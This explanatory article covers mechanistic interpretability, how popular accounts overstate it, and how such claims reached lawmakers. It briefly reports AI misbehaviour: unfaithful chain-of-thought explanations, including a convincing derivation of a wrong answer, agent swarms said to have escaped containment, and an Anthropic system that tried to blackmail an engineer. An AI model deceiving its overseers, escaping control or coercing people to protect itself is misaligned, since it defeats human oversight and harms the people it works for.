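# How popular accounts of AI interpretability shape trust in model decisions

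## What does it mean to say we can see why a model decided?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained model turns an input into an output. Mechanistic interpretability does this by studying the model's internal parts and how they interact. The work is technical, and people outside the field mostly learn about it from popular accounts such as news stories, company posts, executives' essays, testimony and sales pages. Many of these accounts claim that researchers can now see why a model decides as it does, which can mean several things. A manager choosing a system, or a judge looking at a risk score, usually cannot check the technical evidence and so cannot tell which meaning it supports.

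A loan application makes the differences easier to see. Suppose a bank gives a language model a form with an applicant's name, address, income, credit score and requested loan amount, and has it output one word, "approve" or "deny". It outputs "deny", and the applicant asks why. *The Urgency of Interpretability* gives mortgage assessment as a field where the law requires explainable decisions, which keeps opaque models out. That 2025 essay is itself a popular account, written by Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

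### A black box with every number visible

A neural network is a very long calculation. Training adjusts its parameters, which are billions of numbers, little by little to improve the outputs, and they stay fixed afterward. When the loan form goes in, the calculation runs through a stack of layers, and each unit in each layer produces a number for that form, called its activation. A bank with a copy of the model could print every parameter and activation, rerun the calculation and get "deny" again.

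The printout would still have no line reading "income too low". In ordinary software a programmer wrote the rule and somebody can point to it. Amodei borrows a phrase from his co-founder Chris Olah, that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built": people choose the conditions of training, and the internal mechanisms that come out are nobody's design. "Black box" therefore means that nobody has a translation from the numbers to reasons. (Customers of a closed commercial model cannot see the numbers either, but that is only a matter of access.)

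### From numbers to concepts

Some of a network's single units, or neurons, respond to one recognisable thing, but many seem to respond to several unrelated ones. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, give the example of a neuron that is active for pictures of cats and also for pictures of cars. Researchers therefore look for features, patterns of activations that they can match to a human concept. In the loan model, one pattern might appear whenever a form shows irregular income. Bereska and Gavves define a feature more strictly, as a basic unit of the network's representation that cannot be split further, so a feature in their sense may not be anything a loan officer would recognise.

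The usual explanation for the mixed-up neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has units. Each concept gets its own combination of units, and the combinations overlap a little. This is possible because, although a layer with *n* units has only *n* directions at right angles to each other, the number of directions almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. The overlap does little harm as long as few concepts are active at once. Not everyone accepts this explanation. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) proposes, as a working hypothesis, that architectural problems and weak tools caused the famous tangled neurons of one early image model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that single neurons in language models could steer behaviour about as well as trained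 methods.

If concepts do overlap, something has to pull them apart. The common tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second model that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. For an activation pattern *a*, with feature strengths *f(a)* and a rebuilt pattern *â*, training minimises

‖*a* − *â*‖² + λ‖*f(a)*‖₁

where the left-hand term penalises a poor copy and the other penalises using many features, at a price set by λ. Researchers then look at the texts on which a feature is most active and give it a name. Amodei reports more than 30 million features from one mid-sized commercial model, and thinks that even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more.

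Connected features can form a circuit, a set of internal parts said to carry out a particular behaviour. Amodei gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" activates "Austin". In the loan model, a circuit might lead from income and the sum requested, through something like "cannot afford the repayments", to "deny". An attribution graph shows such a path for one output, with estimates of how much each feature influenced the next.

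Researchers test whether a part of the model matters with an intervention, which means changing or removing the part and checking whether the output changes. They might switch off the "irregular income" feature and rerun the form, copy in activations from another applicant's form, or steer the model by adding a pattern to its activations at a chosen strength.

Other explanations do not describe the model's internal parts. A post hoc explanation is an account of an output, made after the output itself, such as a heat map that colours the income field red, a ranked list of inputs, or a paragraph of reasons. A chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. It might state that the sum requested is nine times the applicant's income and that the loan is therefore too risky. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*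 that reading this text does not directly use the model's internals, and that experiments have found the text not entirely faithful to the underlying process.

### Four claims in one sentence

Someone who hears that researchers can see why the model denied the loan might take it in any of four ways:

1. A concept can be read from the model's internals.
2. Changing that concept inside the model changes the output.
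3. The concept drove this particular decision.
4. The account of the decision is complete enough to rule out other causes.

Each claim needs more evidence than the one above it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts findings using computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. The ladder's rungs, which correspond to the first three claims, are association, intervention and the counterfactual (what would have happened in this same case had one thing been different). The paper treats uniqueness, the ruling out of alternatives, as a further requirement. Joshi and colleagues also annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half used wording that a reader could take as stronger than the method allowed. They attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary, not to unreliable results.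 Even so, a journalist who reads such a paper carefully may come away with too strong a claim.

To read a concept from a model's activations, researchers need only a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the concept from them. A probe can detect a concept even if the loan application doesn't mention it. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) examined an open model on loan tasks and found that the name of the applicant's university, Howard or Brigham Young, produced a strong internal signal for race. Such a signal shows that the activations contain information about race, but not whether the model uses it in the loan decision.

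*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) comes close to running the loan example as an experiment. The paper is a preliminary draft by two Bank of England researchers writing in a personal capacity. They made 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications. The applications in each pair were identical except for the name, which was common among Black Americans in one and among White Americans in the other. Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model with 48 layers, approved 27.27% of the applications with White-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names.

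Inside the model, the average gap between the two groups' activations grew from layer to layer and almost vanished only in the final one. Tripathy and Buckmann then added this gap back into the activations, at up to 40 times its natural size. In layers 18 to 24, at full strength, this turned nearly all of the 32 approvals for White-associated names into denials. In the late layers, the gap was widest and race could be read from the activations, but the same procedure hardly changed the output.

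Changing the signal in the middle layers clearly affected the output. But when the model was left unaltered, the two forms in a pair got the same decision in 1,478 of the 1,500 cases. The headline "Researchers found race inside a lending model, and turning it up caused denials" would be accurate, but a rejected applicant who concluded from it that she was denied because of her race would nearly always be wrong, for this model and these forms. In the other 22 pairs, the decision changed with the name, favouring the White-associated name 12 times and the Black-associated name 10 times. The even averages don't reflect what happened to those applicants, and finding out what drove one decision requires testing that decision.

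The steering result is also narrower than it may sound. Magnifying a gap 40 times shows what can distort the model's decisions, which Tripathy and Buckmann reasonably regard as a risk auditors should look for. The effect also differed between models. In Qwen2.5, another open model, steering worked best on approvals for Black-associated names, while in Llama-3.1 it mostly produced incoherent output.

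Even if the bank has tested the one decision and found a cause, its explanation can leave out another cause that mattered just as much. The loan model in effect computes a margin, the score for "approve" minus the score for "deny", and approves if the margin is above zero. Say this applicant starts at +2, and her low income and her postcode each take off 1.5. The margin is −1, so the model denies the loan. Removing either deduction alone would have raised the margin to +0.5 and the bank would have lent, so income and postcode both drove the decision. If the bank reports only her income, its explanation is true but omits the postcode, which is the cause a regulator would most want to know about.

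If each factor takes off 3 instead, the margin is −4, and removing either one leaves it at −1, still a denial. A researcher who tests one factor at a time and looks only at the verdict will conclude that neither mattered. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates the problem with a standard example from philosophy: two children throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it, so removing one changes nothing. Researchers have found a related pattern in language models, where the contribution of backup parts shows up only after someone disables the main part. When Mueller wrote, no one had found large language models with two redundant causes acting at once, as the rocks do. He also notes that contributions in a network generally add up, so each one can be measured. In the loan example, a researcher who records the margin will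 see it move from −4 to −1 when either factor is removed, even though the verdict stays the same.

An interpretability tool can also miss a cause because it has no named feature for it. Tripathy and Buckmann searched Gemma with ready-made sparse autoencoders and found no feature for race, although steering had shown that the information was present and could sway decisions. The autoencoders may have been too small, or the information may be spread over many features. Either way, an auditor who relied on the list of named features would have reported that race played no part inside the model. For years, the main goal of Anthropic's interpretability team was a full account of a model's mechanisms. Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the team's priorities had shifted substantially towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within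 18 months.

### Faithful and convincing explanations

An explanation can convince everyone who reads it and still be wrong about the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish between faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the output, and plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. They warn that researchers often conflate the two. Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on loans, and trains a second program on its officers' past rejection letters to write a letter for each new denial. The letters will cite income and existing debts in sensible prose because the officers' letters did, but nothing ties those reasons to the calculation that produced the denial. Jacovi and Goldberg worry that a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful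 explanation, will take the explanation for the model's reasoning.

Reading an explanation carefully is not enough to tell whether it is faithful to how the model reached its answer, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge that would not need the explanation. An explanation can also improve people's decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat map that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would learn to doubt the outputs with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

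Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Every explanation leaves something out, so a critic can always find an input on which it fails. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model and kind of input. In the case where income and postcode each took off 1.5, "low income" is partly faithful because it names a real factor but omits postcode.

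### Trust and reliance

A loan officer who reads an explanation of a model's decision may believe the model is good and may do what it recommends. The belief is an attitude, called trust, while following the recommendation is a behaviour, called reliance. In *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (explainable AI), Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) take this distinction from a 2004 paper by John Lee and Katrina See, and argue that researchers should measure trust with questionnaires and reliance by watching what people do. They compare two experiments that both set out to study trust. One counted how often people accepted a model's verdict on whether a hotel review was genuine, and found that certain explanations made people accept it more often. The other asked people to rate their trust in a university admissions algorithm, and found that the explanations made no difference. These results are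 compatible because the first experiment measured reliance and the second measured trust.

Trust and reliance often go together, but a loan officer with sixty files to clear by Friday may distrust the model and follow it anyway. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) note that people sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview study, similarly found that students gave teaching staff more credit for expertise but turned more readily to AI for social reasons. The officer's behaviour is what matters to the loan applicant, above all when the model is wrong. Following the model in that case is overreliance, whatever level of trust the officer would report on a questionnaire.

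## How does a research finding turn into a headline?

On 15 October 2026 Goodfire, a start-up that builds interpretability tools, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata's nearly 26,000-word essay arguing that neurons were never as tangled as most researchers believed. By 20 October news sites in China, the United States and Britain had covered it, and one had announced that AI is not a black box. The essay, the first reactions and the news stories came out so close together that a reader can see which qualifications each writer dropped.

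### The claims in the essay

Cammarata helped build the view he now rejects. While at OpenAI, he worked with Chris Olah on InceptionV1, an early image model. Researchers cited its cat-and-car neuron for years as evidence of superposition. He now thinks the neuron detects a V shape. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an article on the Chinese technology site Leiphone, lists a fox's pointed face, a burst of flame and the V-shaped spray from a fireboat among the things that activate it. Round things such as balls and wheels push its activation below zero. The old tool for studying neurons generated a picture that activated the neuron as strongly as possible. Because the training photographs included many cats and dogs, whiskers and fur tended to appear in these pictures whatever shape the neuron was detecting.

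Cammarata calls the general pattern recursive generalisation. A neuron first detects one feature, then adds related ones as training continues. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well think it was detecting unrelated things.

Cammarata's evidence is strongest for the image model. When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, and reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer are now easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly interpretable. Leiphone describes a harsher test, in which Cammarata cut one layer from 480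 neurons to 10 and trained the model from scratch. If superposition were right, the remaining neurons should have responded to mixtures of unrelated things. Instead, each responded to a broader but still coherent set of features, and one detected curves that had previously taken ten neurons to detect.

For language models he offers much less. He and his colleagues estimated from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation, and the two sides can respond to different things. For comparison, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found in 2023 that about 1.7% of the neurons it studied were interpretable by its most generous measure.

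Percentages of poles are easy to misread. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers with 25,600 of these neurons in each, or about 1.6 million neurons and 3.3 million poles. If the estimate holds for the whole model, roughly 65,000 to 130,000 poles remain unexplained. And if 90% of poles have one job each, it doesn't follow that 90% of neurons do, because a neuron's positive and negative poles can have unrelated jobs.

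The figure also depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata acknowledges in a footnote that the share changes with the threshold for weak activations and with the researcher's idea of "one thing". He had cut the number from a draft, but restored it as a rough guide because early reviewers felt lost without one. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found a neuron in a Llama model that adds the name "John" both when the prompt is about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and when it is about the fourth Gospel's author. Whether the neuron has one job or two depends on whether a job means producing a word or recalling a fact. Differences in counting may therefore explain some of the gap between 1.7% and 90%, although Cammarata credits better tools and more modern models.

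The whole essay is labeled a working hypothesis at the top of the page, but the subtitle, also at the top, includes the sentence "We can now understand most neurons in models up to trillions of parameters." A journalist in a hurry could find the boldest version of the claim, in the author's own words, before reaching the first paragraph.

### Five days of retelling

People in the industry responded to the essay before most of the press did. Landymore (2026) reports in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think*, an article for the news site Futurism, that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, praised the essay and that an OpenAI researcher called it a "major moment in scientific history". One commenter joked that even Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known AI pessimist, would have to lower his estimate of the chance of doom. Such remarks about the essay's importance let reporters write about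 the excitement of prominent people without assessing the research itself. The reporting also slightly exaggerated the praise. Landymore's text attributes the "major moment" phrase to one researcher, but the line under his headline credits it to "industry figures".

On 16 October, Leiphone ran a headline declaring, in translation, that AI is not a black box and that 99% of neurons are clearly visible. The article itself limits the 99% to the last layer of the modern vision models that Cammarata's team tested, and it explains that "clean" does not mean that each neuron does only one thing. The headline applies the figure to AI in general. Most readers in 2026 will have taken "AI" to mean chatbots, for which Cammarata's estimate was lower and preliminary, and used a different unit.

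MIT Technology Review ran its story on 19 October under the headline "'We were looking at it wrong': The explosive claim that's upended the AI world". The word "claim" hedges slightly, but the headline doesn't state the finding, so readers learn that something enormous has happened to AI but not what. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary on the site Newsroom America, shows that the article itself included three sceptics and Cammarata's own warnings. The article also explained that the industry was so ready for good news because AI companies had disclosed over the summer that swarms of their agents had escaped containment and caused disruption on the public internet, often without the companies noticing.

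Futurism's page from the same day makes the claim more strongly in its short description than in the article. In the article, Landymore writes that there "may be a way" to see how models think, and adds that everything depends on Cammarata being correct. The description says the essay argues that we can "precisely map" how models think. Search engines and social networks display this kind of text under a link, so people who don't click see only the stronger claim.

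The *International Business Times UK* did better on 20 October by putting an objection directly under its headline, reporting that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks the claim stretches the word "readable" too far. But the headline described Cammarata as the researcher who "helped prove" that AI was a tangled black box. Superposition was a leading explanation that nobody had proved, and a researcher overturning his own proof makes a more dramatic story than one changing his mind about a hypothesis. The same page also presented the audit of poles as a finding that most neurons are readable.

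A claim can become milder when it is retold. The *Media Monitor* headline reported a researcher's claim that AI models "may be easier to understand", which is milder than the headline of the article it summarised. The next morning Newsroom America rewrote its own summary as a news story, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). It kept the "may" and the views of all three sceptics, but no longer attributed those views to MIT Technology Review, so the site appeared to have collected them itself. Neither version included the percentages or mentioned that the language-model audits were preliminary.

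### What the critics objected to

According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the top models work, and wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Cammarata acknowledged that some people had taken his claims too far. He described the news as neither unlimited nor a full solution, and left open how much combinations of neurons matter.

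Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% could both be right, because they measure different things. Cammarata estimated the share of neuron poles for which someone can describe a main function. Hilton was talking about how much of the model's workings anyone understands. Even if every neuron in the bank's loan model had an accurate label, such as "irregular income" or "large sum requested", the bank would still have to find out which neurons pushed this applicant's form towards "deny", how strongly, and how they combined. A label supports at most the claim that somebody can read a concept from the model's internals, which is the weakest claim "we can see why" might make. The open question of how neurons combine is therefore a large one for anyone who wants reasons for a decision.

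Potts's word "hunch" was a fair description of the language-model part of the essay in October, when Goodfire had not yet released its technical results. The company published them on 10 November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes neurons as sparse, predictable and possible to summarise concisely. Shone and Dunlap, who are outside the company, later found some support for this in what neurons add to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, which is encouraging for people who want to study neurons directly. They also confirmed that facts are spread over many neurons, though these neurons generally represent related concepts. Because the 1% figure is a share of sampled cases, it cannot be added to Cammarata's percentages or checked against them.

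*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), published on 28 November, reports a less favourable test. It measures how many neurons 23 open models from several families must each keep active, for each word or piece of a word, to predict almost as well. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold because the largest model has far more neurons. An honest journalist could write "Bigger AI models need a smaller share of their neurons" or "Bigger AI models need twenty times as many neurons", and readers would draw opposite conclusions about whether the models were getting easier to understand.

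All of this coverage reached ordinary readers as a yes-or-no question about whether AI is a black box, rather than as a dispute about units. The October headlines mostly leaned towards no.

### Earlier coverage lost the same things

In May 2024 Anthropic published *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*, a company post about finding features in Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then one of its commercial models. The post called the work the first ever detailed look inside a modern, production-grade language model. It also specified that the millions of features came from the middle layer and gave only a rough map of the model's state halfway through its computation. Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) lost that scope in the headline and recovered part of it in the opening sentence, where the scientists had mapped "portions" of the model's "mind". (Brain comparisons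 were Anthropic's own idea too: an information sheet that Anthropic wrote for lay readers likens the tools to MRI scans and EEG.)

The coverage also lacked a total number of features, because nobody knew it. Anthropic wrote that the millions of features it had found were a small subset of the concepts the model had learned, although "millions of features" sounds like most of a model. Finding all of them with the same method, it wrote, would take far more computing power than training the model had. Axios quoted the researchers' admission that they had no estimate of how many features there were and did not know how they would tell when they had found them all. A map normally gives some idea of how much territory is left, which this research could not do. At least one headline conveyed the scale. The Decoder described the same research as Anthropic shining a candle into the AI black box, which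 is as short and vivid as "map a language model's brain" and much closer to the result.

Popular accounts also tend to cover only successes. Out of millions of features, people remember the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When Anthropic's researchers amplified it, Claude answered a question about its physical form by claiming to be the bridge. When they amplified another feature, which is active when Claude reads scam emails, Claude wrote a scam email, which it would normally refuse to do. These experiments show that the two features can change Claude's behaviour, but not how typical those features are. Anthropic noted that a feature for flattery meant only that Claude could flatter its users, not that it would. Axios left out that distinction and described researchers who could adjust the model's "dials".

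The selection was harder to see in 2025, when Anthropic described new tools as a microscope for AI and traced how Claude produced particular answers. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* retells the best examples. Claude picked the rhyme "rabbit" before writing the line that ended with it. It used the same internal features for "small" in English, French and Chinese. Given a hard maths problem and a wrong hint, it wrote a convincing derivation of the wrong answer, although the researchers found no sign of the calculation inside the model. The research paper presented ten such case studies. Anthropic's researchers also disclosed that their attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, which readers could not have worked out from the ten successes alone.

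IBM's article opens with researchers watching Claude's processes unfold "in real time" and mentions only near the end that tracing even a short prompt can take hours. It also presents the promised benefit for business decisions before the limit that most affects it. Kaoutar El Maghraoui, a scientist at IBM, says that interpretability helps people understand the "why" behind a model's decision, which she calls critical for companies working with their own data. Emanuel Ameisen, an engineer at Anthropic, says further down that there is still much the researchers cannot see, and that most practical uses of Claude involve long documents or complicated code. The tools worked best on simpler tasks. Links to IBM's AI governance products follow both statements.

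In these cases, the caveats usually appeared somewhere on the page. Anthropic put its main ones at the end of a long post, including that researchers can know a model's representations without knowing how the model uses them. Axios put its caveats under the label "Yes, but", after the passage about dials. Anyone who read to the end got a fair account of the research, which someone who saw only the headline in a newsletter or on a colleague's slide would have missed.

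Companies' accounts of their own work can also conflict. *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, a podcast by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, featured Goodfire's founder Eric Ho, and its introduction credits his team with having "successfully disentangled" superposition. Cammarata, also writing for Goodfire, thinks the best-known evidence for superposition was a misreading. A potential customer could take either account as good news about understanding AI, but they cannot both be right about how much superposition there was to disentangle.

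By then the field as a whole had become news, and MIT Technology Review named mechanistic interpretability one of its ten breakthrough technologies for 2026. The choice is defensible, since researchers had learned to find and alter concepts inside commercial models. But people repeat only the field's name and the word "breakthrough" from a list like that, and a manager cannot tell from those which method works on which model, or how often.

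### Where the exaggeration comes in

It is tempting to blame journalists. The best evidence on the question comes from health research, and it points to an earlier step. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities had issued in 2011, along with the journal papers behind them and 668 news stories that followed. They then compared what each document claimed. A press release or news story counted as exaggerated if it went beyond the paper in one of the following ways:

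| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that had it | News stories that had it, after an exaggerated press release | News stories that had it, after a press release without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers to change their behaviour | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause claimed from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about humans from animal research | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Journalists added exaggeration of their own, as the last column shows, but exaggeration was far more common in news stories when the university's press release already contained it. Exaggerated press releases were not clearly more likely to get coverage, so there was little sign that universities gained from exaggerating.

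The middle row is the closest to interpretability. A writer turns a correlation into a cause when they hear that a model's activations contain information about race and report that race drove its decisions. Sumner and colleagues used the journal paper as their standard, so their method could not detect a paper that was itself worded too strongly. That matters here because Joshi and colleagues found such wording in roughly half of the interpretability claims they examined. Many interpretability findings also never pass through a university press office. Anthropic's 2024 post served as a press release, and Cammarata's essay was both a research report and publicity, with a title and a bold subtitle that were in place before any reporter covered it.

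An observational study like this one cannot rule out that some findings invite exaggeration from press officers and journalists alike. Adams, Challenger and colleagues therefore ran a randomised trial with nine British press offices, reported in *Claims of causality in health news* (2019). They assigned each of 312 press releases on health research to have a headline and main claims that matched the strength of the evidence, an explicit caveat about cause and effect, both, or neither. They then examined 2,257 news stories.

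The effect was small when press releases were grouped by the version assigned to them. News headlines matched the evidence 56% of the time when the press release was supposed to match it, and 52% otherwise. But press offices did not always use the assigned version, and some press releases in the comparison group were cautious anyway. When press releases were grouped by their actual content, the figures were 60% and 32%. This second comparison is no longer properly randomised, so it may overstate the effect. Neither analysis gave any sign that press releases got less coverage when their headlines and claims were accurate, so the results don't support the usual excuse for inflating them.

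Caveats carried over from press releases to news stories less often than headlines did. When a press release included the explicit statement about cause and effect, about 20% of the resulting stories included one too, compared with almost none when it didn't. No trial like this has tested news about AI, but if it works the same way, "middle layer only" is much more likely to reach the public from the title of a company's post than from its second-to-last paragraph.

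## Where have these claims reached people who make decisions?

Lobbyists, executives and vendors also write popular accounts of interpretability, often for the people who decide what to regulate or buy. Written statements to governments are usually public, so the claims in them are easy to document. It is harder to show that the intended readers paid attention to those claims, and harder still to show that the claims changed their decisions.

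### The black box problem, "resolved"

In November 2023 Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, sent President Biden an open letter defending open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and run. The firm wrote that supporters of AI safety rules often mention that AI models are black boxes, but that recent advances in the industry had "resolved this issue". Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) quote the sentence in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a web page that accompanies their book on the dangers of AI, and report that the firm later repeated the claim to the UK Parliament. Casado (2023), a partner at the firm, also made the claim to a US Senate forum on 6 December, writing in *Written Statement of Martin Casado* that the industry had "now solved this problem".

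Andreessen Horowitz seems to have adapted the same text for each audience. Casado warned the senators that competition with China threatened "America's place as a technological beacon". The firm's written evidence on large language models to a House of Lords committee has the same passage, but about the UK's place.

The black box sentence was a small part of these documents, but the argument for open models relied on it. Casado compared open source to peer review, with thousands or even millions of people checking each line of code for flaws. That description is reasonable for ordinary software, but it applies to a model's parameters only if someone has found a way to translate them into reasons. Casado asserted that the industry had found one, but named no paper, method or model.

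Interpretability researchers were saying the opposite. The best-known recent advance was Anthropic's work of October 2023, which used a sparse autoencoder to find features in a small, one-layer language model. Nobody knew yet whether the method would work on a commercial model. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said that almost any machine learning researcher should have known the firm's statement was false, and Leo Gao, who worked on interpretability at OpenAI, said in 2024 that "we don't understand how neural networks work". Both remarks come from Yudkowsky and Soares, who campaign against building more powerful AI, but nobody from the firm's side has offered a technical defence of the statement.

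Two of the people behind the claim later gave it up. The programmer John Carmack, who had signed the letter to Biden, said he had not proofread it. He called the sentence "clearly incorrect" and added that he did not care much about the issue. Casado also conceded, when pressed, that the claim was untrue. *Lies and deception*, a 2024 article by Lovely that is very hostile to the firm, reported that Casado still had the claim pinned to the top of his Twitter profile months after this retraction. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no attempt by the firm or the signatories to correct the record with either government. Casado made his concession on social media, and the copy of his forum statement on Senator Chuck Schumer's website has no correction attached.

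Casper (2024), in *EIS XIII*, argued that Anthropic oversold its interpretability work with general statements such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models", and that this seemed to have led to the claim that the problem was solved. One reader replied that Anthropic's researchers had been clear about how much remained to be done. Another thought the firm that made the claim was lying to governments rather than misled by Anthropic's publicity. Casper accepted that the researchers listed their limitations well, but thought they should also write defensively because other people would misuse their statements.

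The dates weaken part of Casper's case. The paper he was reviewing came out in May 2024, half a year after the letter, so only Anthropic's earlier, more modest work could have influenced the firm. Because the firm never cited any research, nobody can tell whether it had misread a particular result or had none in mind. Casper's advice about defensive writing is sensible either way, but it would have done little about a sentence that a signatory had not proofread.

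### What the governments did

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) cites the firm's evidence several times, on market power and on the danger that big companies will shape regulation to suit themselves, and quotes its warning against a "government-protected cartel". But the committee disagreed with the firm about the black box. It wrote that people typically describe a model's process as a black box because it is not always possible to trace how an input leads to an output, "though efforts are underway". It also said it was unclear how quickly language models should be used in high-stakes settings, such as critical national infrastructure, partly because these processes are hard to interpret.

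The committee did make recommendations that Andreessen Horowitz would have liked. It wanted the government to make market competition an explicit policy objective and to avoid stifling low-risk providers of open models. But a witness from Stability AI, which releases open models, had asked for nearly the same objective, and the committee's reasons concerned competition. A person can hold that view without believing that the black box problem is solved. There is no sign that Andreessen Horowitz's claim about that problem persuaded the committee.

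Less is known about the Senate. The U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists Casado among the contributors, along with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks who has warned about AI's risks, and the head of the institute where Yudkowsky works. So the four senators who hosted the forum received the claim along with statements from people who would have disputed it. In May 2024 the same senators, as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published a policy roadmap that still treated opacity as a legal problem. They wrote that the opaque nature of some AI systems may be unacceptable where US law requires a clear understanding of how an automated system works.

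The White House came closer to what the firm wanted. In *White House says there’s no need to restrict ‘open source’ AI*, O'Brien (2024) reported in July 2024 that the administration saw no need for restrictions for now. The documents establish that the firm made the false claim, but not that the claim reached the president or shaped his policy. The firm's letter also made arguments about competition, academic research and security, which many other people were making too, and the decision came eight months after the letter.

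Some claims can be traced further than this. Lovely's article is mainly about SB 1047, a Californian bill on catastrophic AI risks that Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against in 2024. According to the article, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li repeated in *Fortune* a false claim that the bill would devastate open-source AI, and several members of Congress made a different false claim in a letter to the governor. Nancy Pelosi then cited both Li and the letter when she opposed the bill, and OpenAI cited Pelosi and the other members in its own letter of opposition. These citations do not prove that any of them would have supported the bill otherwise. Nobody has produced a comparable chain of citations for the "resolved" sentence, which critics have repeated far more often than supporters. Astral Codex Ten's *Links For February 2024* (2024), for example, passed it on to the blog's many readers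 under the label "Claim".

By July 2025 the US government had adopted nearly the opposite position. The Trump White House wrote in its AI Action Plan that the inner workings of the most advanced AI systems are "poorly understood", and that technologists often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output. The plan presents this mainly as an obstacle to using AI, because unpredictable systems are hard to deploy in defence and other areas where lives are at stake. It recommends that DARPA, the US military's research agency, lead a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness, and that several departments organise a hackathon in which academics test AI systems for transparency and security flaws, among other things.

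The same plan encourages open-source models. The drafters evidently saw no contradiction between supporting open models and admitting that nobody understands them well, so it is even less likely that Andreessen Horowitz's policy goals ever depended on the black box claim. The plan's passage on interpretability resembles the essay Amodei had published three months earlier, which called for much more work on the problem. The drafters may have read it, but many researchers were saying similar things, so the resemblance doesn't show that Amodei influenced the plan.

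Claims about how little we understand AI have reached legislators too. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), a peer quoted Amodei as saying that maybe we understand 3% of how AI systems work. The peer then described an experiment in which an Anthropic system tried to blackmail an engineer, and urged the government to act. The record shows that a legislator heard a popular claim and used it, but not that ministers changed anything. As with the percentages in the coverage of Cammarata's essay, nobody hearing the figure in the chamber could tell what it was 3% of.

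### What the law requires a bank to explain

A rejected loan applicant in the European Union can have a legal right to an explanation, and in February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice set out what that explanation must contain, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her not creditworthy enough. She asked how the agency had reached that result. The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer makes such a decision without real human involvement.

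The judges ruled that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. They said that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. They suggested that the company might meet the requirement by telling her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two interests.

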